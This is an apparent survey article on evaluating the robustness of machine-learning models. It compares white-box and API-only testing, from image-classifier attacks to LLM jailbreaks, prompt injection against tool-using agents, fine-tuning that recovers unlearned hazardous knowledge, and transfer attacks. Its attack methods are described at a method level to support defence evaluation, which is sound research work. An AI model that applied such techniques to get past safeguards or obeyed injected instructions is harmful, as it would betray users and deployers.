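# Closed-Weight Frontier Models and the Limits of White-Box Robustness Evaluation

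## How white-box robustness evaluation works, and what a closed API withholds

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working properly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Most of what researchers know about measuring it comes from image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "panda" or "truck". Over about a decade of work on these classifiers, researchers came to expect that whoever tests a defence gets the complete model, including its weights (the numbers it learns in training that determine its output), and that anyone else can repeat the test.

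Language models only partly fit that norm. Some are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run them. The strongest are mostly closed-weight, meaning the weights stay on the developer's servers and outsiders can use the models only through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. A tester using an API lacks several things that the image research took for granted, and that research best shows what they were useful for.

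### The worst-case problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a typical example with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a human eye. The network labels the original correctly but mislabels the second, which researchers call an adversarial example. Classifiers with excellent test scores make these mistakes too, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took as a sign that they do not learn the concepts behind the labels.

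To measure the weakness, a tester first has to fix a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give the usual formula for the damage that a limited attacker can cause:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

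The robustness of an image classifier *f* can be measured by its average worst-case loss. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the worst case is the altered image *x′* that gives the highest loss *L*, among all those whose distance *D* from *x* is at most *ε*. The loss grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. The most common distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. With the customary budget of *ε* = 8/255, no pixel value changes by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

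The "max" is what makes this hard. Random testing will not find it: as Carlini and colleagues calculate, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Exact calculation is out of reach as well, since the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases in reasonable time) even for networks with a single layer, according to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*. So testers approximate the maximum with a search, and the standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

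1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step in that direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed too far back inside the budget, and return to step 2 until the loss stops rising.

In symbols, each round computes

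$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

where *α* is the step size and *Proj* the pulling back. Step 2 is where access comes in. To compute the gradient, the attacker works backwards through every layer of the network, and for that needs the weights.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used adversarial training, which puts PGD inside the training loop so that the network learns from the worst examples the attack can find at each stage. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of test images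 correctly under this attack, and 64% under weaker attacks that did not use its weights.

The 46% is an upper bound. An attack can prove that a model fails on a given image, but when it finds nothing, the reason may be that the model is robust or that the search was poor. If a classifier gets 400 of 1,000 images wrong, with or without an attack, its robust accuracy (the share of images it gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget) is at most 60%, and a better attack could lower that figure. A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a particular image will alter the classifier's correct answer, so if a tester can certify 300 of the images, robust accuracy is at least 30%. In practice the gap between the two bounds is wide, and Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible,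 and More Measurable Objectives*, note that most certification methods did not scale to large datasets or added a lot of computation. Almost all claims about robustness therefore rest on failed attacks, and their reliability depends on how good those attacks were.

### Why testers want the weights

One reason for the white-box norm, under which the tester has full access to weights and gradients, is that it allows the strongest test. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and can also compute gradients. Carlini and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attack implies robustness to black-box attack, but not the reverse. In one case, going by Mądry's two figures, a tester without the weights would have credited the same network with 18 more points.

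Another reason comes from cryptography. The 19th-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning and add that anything a defender does keep secret must meet two conditions. It must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out and subtract it. The weights of a large model do badly on the first condition, because a developer whose weights leak would have to train another model to replace them.

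A white-box test may be the wrong way to measure the threat from today's outside attackers, who do not have a closed model's weights. Carlini and colleagues say that a spam filter whose attackers cannot access the model calls for a different evaluation from one that probes the worst case of a self-driving car's vision. But white-box testing is still relevant if the weights are stolen, or if outsiders could find black-box attacks that a tester using the same methods for a few weeks missed.

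The most important reason in practice was gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it gives the attacker's search no useful direction but leaves the adversarial examples in place, so it looks robust because the search fails. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and seven of the defences relied on a form of masking. Some put a step with no usable derivative in front of the classifier, others added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

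These defences were fairly simple to get around once the attacker knew how they worked. If a defence first cleans up the image with a filter that has no derivative, the cleaned image is still close to the original, so the attacker can run the filter as usual on the forward pass and compute the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. If a defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. With such techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely, cutting accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9% (counting the defence alone where its inventors had combined it with adversarial training), and one partially, cutting it to 55%. Mądry's adversarial training, one of the two other defences they tested, neither of which masked gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

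Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking: attacks that ignore gradients do better than attacks that use them, random guessing finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, and an attacker with no limit on the size of the change still falls short of 100% success. Most of these signs come from comparing a gradient attack with another method, and a tester who has only an API can run only the other method.

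### Adaptive attacks and a shared benchmark

The field concluded that a defence must be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed against that specific defence. Running existing attacks with their default settings is of "very limited utility", according to Carlini and colleagues, because those attacks were developed against older defences. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included some kind of adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017.

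In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they took from three leading conferences, though almost all had come with adaptive evaluations. They needed no new techniques. For each defence they read the paper and the source code, guessed why the original test might have missed a weakness, wrote a loss function to exploit it, and tried again when it failed. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, and they did not claim that the underlying ideas were worthless. It does show that a defender's own failed attacks prove little, even when the defender has full access and means well. The result also depended on the source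 code, which was public or available on request in every case.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, shows how an estimate of robustness can keep falling under stronger attacks. The defence keeps only the largest activations (the intermediate values a network computes) in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can therefore switch different units on and off, which makes the gradient useless. Its inventors reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. A standard battery of attacks reduced that to 18.50%, and when Croce and colleagues ran one attack from the battery, which uses no gradients, from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The black-box attack had beaten the white-box ones, which is one of the warning signs, and the testers could recognise it because they had both kinds of attack.

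AutoAttack, a battery of four attacks, is the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up to make robustness tests comparable. AutoAttack consists of two variants of PGD, a third gradient attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it, and the gradient-free Square Attack. Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, and none needs manual tuning. The organisers rerun the test independently of the people who submit a model, and publish any lower accuracy that someone else's adaptive attack produces. Square Attack triggers a warning if it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

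This works only because the organisers restrict which models may enter. A model must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run its own optimisation procedure while classifying. Its developers must share the trained model, though not necessarily with the public, or the entry counts as unverified and the organisers may remove it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules exclude some legitimate defences, but they preferred reliable numbers to open entry.

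The RobustBench rankings show the value of white-box evaluation. In late 2020, four proposed defences, two of them from leading conferences, scored around 90% on ordinary images but kept less than 1.5% accuracy under attack, while a network with no defence kept 0%. Other defences have improved. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget, accuracy under attack was 44.04% for Mądry's method, 65.87% for the best entry of late 2020, and 75.28% for the most robust of the 98 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists in this category, out of 186 overall. That model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, so after years of work on a narrow and well-defined problem, a standard attack still lowers the best entry's accuracy by 18 points. Croce and colleagues also warn that small pixel changes may not represent the threats that a deployed system meets.

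### From images to language models

Attacks on language models have different goals. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse, for example by wrapping a dangerous request in a role-play. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in outside content such as a web page or an e-mail, and a model that reads it for a user follows them against the user's wishes. The usual measure for both is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack produces the forbidden behaviour. Like the accuracy figures above, the ASR is a one-sided bound. If an attack succeeds in 30% of cases, the best possible attack succeeds in at least 30%.

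That holds only if the successes are real, and counting them is harder than checking a label. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that "harmful" has no formal definition, so testers often use another language model to judge the answers. They add that many of these judges count any reply short of a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. This inflates the ASR. A strong attack may also fool the judge and make the ASR too low.

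The attacker also has no budget *ε* and may use any text that does not simply ask the model to repeat a harmful passage. Because text comes in separate tokens (words or pieces of words), an attacker cannot make the tiny adjustments that PGD makes to pixels. The attacker must instead search through combinations of tokens, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. Schwinn and colleagues reported in early 2025 that automatic attacks typically stayed well below 100% ASR even on undefended language models, while white-box attacks on undefended image classifiers generally broke them completely. They also reported that human jailbreakers still did better than the algorithms. Access to the weights still gives a tester more to work with, but a failed gradient attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Testers also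 can no longer identify a bad test by checking whether an unlimited attacker always succeeds.

### What a closed API withholds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) ranks levels of access to a model, where each level allows all the tests possible at the level below.

| Access | What the tester has | Attacks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Manual attacks, attacks carried over from other models, search without gradients |
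| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Search that uses the probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, without a copy of the weights | Gradient attacks, attacks on internal activations, fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own data) |
| White-box | The weights themselves | No new attack, but the tester can copy the model |

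Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which is separate from the ladder and covers documentation, training data, source code and the developer's internal findings. The boundaries between types of access are not sharp. For example, a developer may let customers fine-tune a model through the API without showing them its weights, which gives them more than black-box access but much less than white-box access. The third step matters for closed models because it allows thorough testing without giving the tester a copy of the model. As of January 2024, though, the outside audits of leading proprietary systems that they knew of had relied on black-box access, with limited documentation at most.

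An ordinary customer of a closed model is at or near the bottom of the access ladder and lacks five things. The most obvious is the weights, without which the customer can't compute gradients, run PGD in any form, or make the comparison that reveals gradient masking.

The customer also cannot see the system prompt (the instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's text) or any filters that may screen requests and replies. The API exposes the system as a whole, and Casper and colleagues note that black-box access gives no way to study a filter separately from the model. When a request fails, the tester cannot tell which part of the system stopped it.

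Closed APIs also return only a few token probabilities, or none. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers usually work with its logarithm, the logprob. An attacker who can read logprobs learns whether a changed prompt has made the forbidden answer slightly more likely, even while the model still refuses.

A closed API can also leave it unclear which version of a model was tested. Rando and colleagues observe that developers update many closed models silently and often patch them as soon as someone reports a new attack, which is good for users but makes it unclear which system a published result describes. A provider may offer a snapshot, a dated version that it promises not to change, but that promise lasts only while the snapshot is available. Croce and colleagues could correct the 52.4% claimed for k-Winners-Take-All because they could attack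 the model itself.

Finally, identical requests to a chat system can return different text. These systems normally pick each token partly at random, and the output can vary even when the temperature, which controls this randomness, is set to zero. RobustBench excluded classifiers whose output varies like this because "robust accuracy" no longer means the same thing for them. Someone testing a closed language model cannot avoid the problem that way, and a single refusal is one sample from a distribution that nobody outside the company can inspect.

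## Controlled experiments: the same open model attacked with and without its weights

When an attack on a closed model fails, nobody outside the company can check what an attacker with the weights would have found. With an open-weight model, researchers can test attacks both with and without the weights, and the difference gives an idea of how far a black-box test overstates robustness. The comparison is hard to interpret because "access" covers both the model and any defence around it, and most experiments change more than one thing at a time.

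### Attacking around a defence and through it

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested how much it matters whether the attacker knows about the defence. They added published defences to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each (Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B). Four of the defences always treat a given prompt the same way. PPL rejects prompts made of improbable text, ICD adds examples of a model refusing harmful requests, self-reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly, and PAT uses a form of adversarial training. Two others change the prompt at random, replacing or masking each token with a probability of 25%, and a second model then repairs the text.

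The attack adds 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps changing them to make the model more likely to comply. In one version, the attacker tunes these tokens on the bare model and then tries the finished prompt on the defended model. In the other, the attacker tunes them through the entire defended system. Chen and colleagues call the first version black-box and the second white-box, but both attackers have the language model itself, and the first lacks only the defence.

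The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that each system refused, first when the attacker ignored the defence and then when the attack ran through it.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPL | 98% → 0% | 70% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| ICD | 96% → 0% | 94% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Self-reminder | 86% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| PAT | 86% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 100% → 0% |
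| Random replacement | 92% → 82% | 100% → 86% | 100% → 82% |
| Random masking | 86% → 86% | 100% → 88% | 100% → 80% |

A tester who ignored the four deterministic defences would have measured 70% to 100% robustness, but the attack that ran through them reduced it to almost zero. These near-zero scores may slightly understate robustness, because the judge only looked for a fixed list of refusal phrases. Chen and colleagues don't conclude that the defences are worthless in practice, since real attackers usually know less than this one.

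They then removed parts of the attack one at a time, using Llama-3-8B with the PPL filter and a budget of 100 steps. The complete attack succeeded on 88.0% of requests. Success fell to 8.0% when they tuned the tokens on the bare model, and to 9.3% when they let the text split into tokens differently during tuning and testing, which a single extra space can cause. The complete attack does not use gradients. It tries replacements for individual tokens and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely. Surprisingly, success fell to 42.7% when they put gradients back in to choose the replacements. The three runs with gradients varied a lot (42%, 82% and 4%), but the best of them did worse than the worst run without gradients.

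The strongest attack here needed the model's token probabilities, the exact tokenisation and a way to run the whole defended system, but no gradients. That is more access than a closed API usually offers, but much less than PGD needs on an image classifier.

### A lower bound for random defences

The two random defences still refused at least 80% of requests when the attack ran through them, but Chen and colleagues do not believe the defences are that strong. Twenty tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean. For example, an added instruction to refuse and explain the danger might make a harmful request look harmless to a filter. Chen and colleagues think the randomness obstructs the search and keeps it from finding prompts that would work, much as gradient masking did with images.

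Their own results on Vicuna-7B support this. An attack called ICA, which puts five worked examples before the request and uses no knowledge of the defence, reduced refusals to 16% against random replacement and 30% against random masking. Without a defence, the model refused 66% of the time under ICA, so both defences made the attack more effective. The attack that ran through the defence did worse than ICA, with refusals at 82% and 86%. As with images, a less informed attacker doing better is a warning sign.

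Because attacks are unreliable here, Chen and colleagues also calculate a certificate, using a method called randomised smoothing. They apply it to a safety detector, a model that reads a prompt and gives it a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). The smoothed detector makes many randomly altered copies of the prompt and averages their scores. If the random alteration is masking, the guarantee takes four steps:

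1. The attacker changes *d* tokens of a harmful prompt.
2. Each token has a probability *β* of being masked, so all the changed tokens disappear together with probability *β* to the power *d*. In those copies, the original and the altered prompt look identical and get the same score.
3. For all the other copies, assume the worst, which is that the original prompt scored 1 and the altered one scores 0.
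4. Subtract that loss from the original average score.

Writing *g* for the smoothed score, *x* for the original prompt and *x*adv for the altered one, this gives

$$g(x_{adv}) \ge g(x) - (1-\beta^{d})$$

If this minimum is still above the detector's alarm threshold, no change of *d* tokens can get the prompt past it. The calculation is longer for random replacement, because every altered copy has some chance of arising from either prompt. Chen and colleagues sort the possible copies by how much less likely the attack makes them, and assume that the detector's original score came from those whose probability falls most. This has the same form as the knapsack problem, where one fills a limited space with the most favourable items first.

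The guarantee weakens quickly as more tokens change. With *β* at 25% and a detector that gives the original prompt a perfect score, changing three tokens lowers the guaranteed score to 1.6%. To certify anything, the researchers had to set the alarm threshold at 0.000046, about one in 22,000. When they raised it to 0.1, the average certified change fell to zero. They chose the low threshold by checking it on harmless prompts, but they say this does not independently estimate how many harmless prompts the detector would wrongly block.

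At that threshold and a masking or replacement rate of 10%, a detector built on OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o was guaranteed to withstand any change of up to 2.02 tokens on average. This is close to the limit for such short prompts, because by the researchers' count, changing about three tokens is typically enough to remove the harmful meaning. When they lengthened the prompts by repeating each request five times, this limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the guarantee for a Llama-3-8B detector with a replacement rate of 25% reached only 6.62.

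These results include GPT-4o because the method needs only the detector's outputs, with a million samples per prompt, and no weights. In principle, a customer of a closed model could therefore calculate such a guarantee. It would cover a detector that the customer had built from the model, using the customer's own noise, and only against attacks that change a few tokens, not those that rewrite the whole request, for example as a scene in a novel.

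### Search, reinforcement learning and people

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search or human effort.

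| Defence | How it works | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
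| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Search | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after it reads a suspicious text. Reinforcement learning produced texts that passed the check but still switched the model to another task, which it performed with over 80% accuracy.

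The search attack never touches the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues ran it mainly on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which a model uses tools such as e-mail and calendars and may come across injected instructions. It works in rounds:

1. A language model reads earlier attempts and their results, and writes eight new injections.
2. The program places them in the target system and records what the system does.
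3. Another language model comments on each result and scores it from 1 to 10. A plain yes or no would not tell the search which failures came close.
4. The program stores the best attempts, keeps some variety among them, and picks a few for the next round.

The reinforcement-learning attack is similar, except that the attacking model's weights also change as it learns which attempts score well. For several defences, the score included the probability the target model assigned to the forbidden answer, which an attacker cannot calculate without token probabilities. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

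Humans did best where the researchers could compare methods. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69% with a limit of 800 queries. This comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each combination and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The researchers ran their gradient attack only on RPO, where it was about as good as reinforcement learning, so the study does not rank all four methods. They say that gradient attacks on text are still unreliable and recommend working with the text directly.

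With image models, a short program using gradients could break most defences far better than any person. With language models, small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and people have an advantage because they understand what the words mean. Losing the gradients therefore seems to hinder a tester less than it did with images. Testing through an API may still not be good enough, because the attacks that worked relied on a lot of other information.

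Without knowing how the MELON defence worked, the search reached a 76% success rate against it on the open model Llama-3.3-70B. Once the researchers gave the attacker the paper and the code, it found injections that behave harmlessly during MELON's second run, and success rose to 95%. Knowing the defence added 19 points, compared with 70 points or more for the deterministic defences that Chen and colleagues tested. The gain was probably smaller because the attacker on MELON could try hundreds of prompts on the defended system and learn from the results, while Chen and colleagues' black-box attacker never queried the defended system. Attackers seem able to learn much of what a secret defence hides through ordinary use.

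The same search indicates how much a standard test can understate a closed model's vulnerability. AgentDojo's standard injection never succeeded against OpenAI's closed GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. With Spotlighting added, the search succeeded in 47%, the lowest figure in that part of the study. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise these figures, but they did not test this.

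### The attacker's budget

Every success rate depends on how long the attacker kept trying. When Chen and colleagues ran their attack on the PPL filter for 500 steps instead of 100, its success rate rose from 88.0% to 99.3%. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, normally tries 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, for a 20-token addition. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Successful attacks took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The median was 13 on Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence and 58 on GPT-5 Mini.

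These numbers provide information that ASR alone does not. Two models can both fail in 90% of cases, but one may fail after a dozen attempts and the other after a day of computing. Nasr and colleagues still do not count the second as secure. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can overcome in 24 hours does not offer the protection of cryptography, which would take more computation to break than any existing technology can provide. Their position makes sense for deciding whether a defence works in principle, but the number of attempts also matters for estimating the risk from ordinary users of a product, and a tester with an API should at least report it.

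### Changing the model instead of the prompt

An attacker with the weights can also alter the model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether this could reveal weaknesses that prompts miss. A tampering attack changes either the weights, for example through a little extra training, or the activations while the model is running. The researchers draw on the engineering practice of designing buildings to withstand loads several times heavier than they are expected to carry.

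One experiment used eight methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, to make Llama-3-8B forget dangerous biology. It measured what was left with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25. The original model scored 0.70. After unlearning, the best version from each method scored between 0.24 and 0.32, so the knowledge seemed to be gone.

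The researchers then attacked these models with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering. Each attack had to work for any question, so it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer. The best prompt attack on each model raised the score only to between 0.27 and 0.39. Under the best tampering attack, seven of the eight models scored between 0.57 and 0.71. The eighth scored 0.36, but it had lost much of its ability to write fluent text. Representation rerouting, the method that best balanced forgetting with general ability, scored 0.26 before the attacks, 0.28 under prompts and 0.66 under tampering. As few as 16 steps of extra training could undo the best unlearning methods.

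Someone who could only prompt these models would have concluded that most of them no longer knew the material. The knowledge was still there, or at least recoverable with a few training steps, and a better prompt attack might one day reach it. Che and colleagues also found that models more vulnerable to tampering tended to be more vulnerable to prompts the developers had not trained against. Extra training was generally more effective than the best prompt attack, so it can serve as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve.

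The estimate is an observed pattern, not a proven one. On the original model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack scored 0.75 and the best tampering attack 0.71. A high score under tampering doesn't mean that any prompt will get the same result. A low score is the most informative, because a model that still fails after tampering is unlikely to succeed with a prompt. The question is simpler for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can tamper with them. With a closed model, only the developer or a tester with special access can run the full set of attacks. However, some companies sell fine-tuning through their API, and Che and colleagues cite earlier work that jailbroke GPT-3.5 with as few as ten training examples.

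### Closed and open models side by side

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on a larger scale in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security). The survey covers 272 papers, with the collection updated to May 2026. The researchers also ran 20 attacks on eleven models, using the same 100 harmful requests and the same language model as the main judge throughout.

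Five of the models were open, and the researchers ran them themselves, so they could use 16 attacks that don't need the weights and four that do. The table compares the strongest attack of each kind on each model, with no defence added.

| Model | Best attack without the weights | Best attack with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 98.0% |
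| Phi-4-instruct | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.0% | 78.0% |

On four of the models, having the weights improved the attack by 1 to 11 points. On Qwen3-8B, the best attack without them did 19 points better. The comparison gives the attacks without weights more chances to succeed, since there were 16 of them, but it fits with the results above. When a small model has no added defence, a good prompt attack without the weights finds most of what an attack with them finds.

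The survey's main comparison is between different models. Averaged over the 16 attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) was 26.5% for the six models the researchers reached through an API and 36.8% for the five they ran themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to access alone, because the API models are also larger, have had different safety training and run under their providers' own policies.

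Part of the gap was there before anyone attacked. The open models complied with 36.0% of the harmful requests when asked directly, and the API models with 10.3%. An attack can then do two things to a request. It can turn a safe answer into a harmful one, or it can accidentally turn a harmful answer into a safe one, for instance when the model does not understand the disguised request. The ASR adds these up:

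$$\text{ASR under attack} = \text{ASR without attack} + \text{newly harmful} - \text{newly safe}$$

For the API models this is 10.3 + 20.4 − 4.2 = 26.5. For the open models it is 36.0 + 21.2 − 20.3, which gives 36.8 after rounding. The attacks broke new requests at almost the same rate in both groups, and the 0.8-point difference was well within the margin of error. But they spoiled far more answers from the open models. Ministral-8B complied with 55.2% of plain requests but only 24.8% of disguised ones, because it often could not decode a request hidden in code, reversed words or pictures made of characters. Its lower ASR on disguised requests reflected weaker ability and was little evidence of safety.

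The grouping also blurs the comparison, because one of the six API models, DeepSeek-V3, is an open-weight model that the researchers used through an API. It had the highest ASR of the six, at 49.2%, and without it the average falls to 22.0%. The five closed models range from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 46.1% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash, so knowing that a model is closed doesn't help much in predicting its ASR.

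The judging setup can affect an attack's measured success as much as the target model does. Hong and colleagues had the same judging model score one attack's saved outputs twice, once alongside the original harmful request and once alongside the disguised prompt. The share scored as harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. Changing the language model that writes this attack's prompts raised its success rate against Qwen3-8B from 27% to 61%. Differences of ten points between closed and open models are small compared with these.

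### Open models as stand-ins

If weights make better tests possible, academics could study models with public weights, as Schwinn and colleagues propose. They want university researchers to focus on open, deterministic systems that others can retest, and to stop chasing the highest success rate against the latest commercial model. They argue that companies will do the scaling, while academics have the independence to find fault and no product to protect. They also point out that even models with seven billion parameters are still hard to make robust, and the zeros in Chen and colleagues' table support this.

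They also predicted that outsiders, who had re-tested more than 50 published defences for image classifiers, would rarely do the same for language models, because the models cost too much to run and the attacks are too inefficient. Nasr and colleagues have since re-tested twelve language-model defences, but many of these researchers work at the companies that build the models, so their study may support the prediction more than it refutes it.

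Schwinn and colleagues discuss several objections themselves. Research on a bare open model does not test the filters around a commercial product, or how well its provider spots users who send suspicious numbers of messages. Simplified tests can also encourage false confidence. Some image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes failed when the colours or weather in the picture changed, and people discovered by hand that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading language models.

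Researchers can make up for some of this by adding safeguards to open models, as the experiments above did, but the results depend heavily on which safeguard they add. On the API models in the survey by Hong and colleagues, a crude filter on replies cut the average ASR from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 60.6 points, which is too large a loss for a commercial product. Schwinn and colleagues think that filters may work better for text than they did for images, because a filter can judge what a text means. Nasr and colleagues got past all four filters they attacked, but three of those were small public models, and a company's private filters may be better or worse.

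The other difficulty is that open models trail the best closed ones. In 2025 Schwinn and colleagues wrote that open models were advancing fast enough to make tests of proprietary ones less necessary, but conceded that research on open models might always lag. The lag can also distort results. CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises a request in a code the model must decipher, was the strongest of the 16 against GPT-4.1 (94%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (68%), but not against any of the five small open models, which often failed to follow disguised requests. A researcher who worked only on those models could underestimate a kind of attack that becomes more dangerous as models improve.

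Researchers can study some questions only on commercial systems. For these, Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies offer research APIs with model versions that stay fixed for a guaranteed period, and share more information about the safeguards around those models.

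## Transfer experiments: attacks built on open models and tried on closed ones

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the weights of an open model (the surrogate) to build an input that breaks it, then sends that input to a closed model (the target). The attacker needs no gradients or token probabilities from the target and few or no queries to it, so the provider has little chance to notice anything until the attack arrives. The attack works only if the two models share weaknesses, and researchers first learned how often this happens by studying image classifiers.

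### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers that returned a label for each image and nothing else. They trained a network of their own to imitate the target:

1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit, and choose a kind of network that suits the task.
2. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
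3. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
4. For each input, use the substitute's gradients to find the direction in which its output changes fastest, move the input a small step that way, and add the result to the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a few rounds.
6. Run a gradient attack on the substitute and send the altered images to the target.

Step 4 queries the model on inputs where its output changes quickly and the substitute needs the most examples. When the researchers queried random noise instead, the substitute learned nothing useful. They started with 100 images and had 6,400 labels after six rounds.

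"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" first tests its attack on MetaMind, a service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, whose design and weights they never saw. They then trained a substitute model to copy it. A substitute that started from 150 digits reached only 81.20% accuracy, but MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the images they altered with its help. Another, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached 67.00% accuracy, and MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72% of its images. An inaccurate substitute can still work because it only has to place the boundaries between classes roughly where the target does.

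*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered images. The attack needed labels for only 800 inputs to train a substitute model. The method also got past defences from earlier papers, because defending the target doesn't change the substitute's gradients. Transfer attacks are therefore a useful check for gradient masking.

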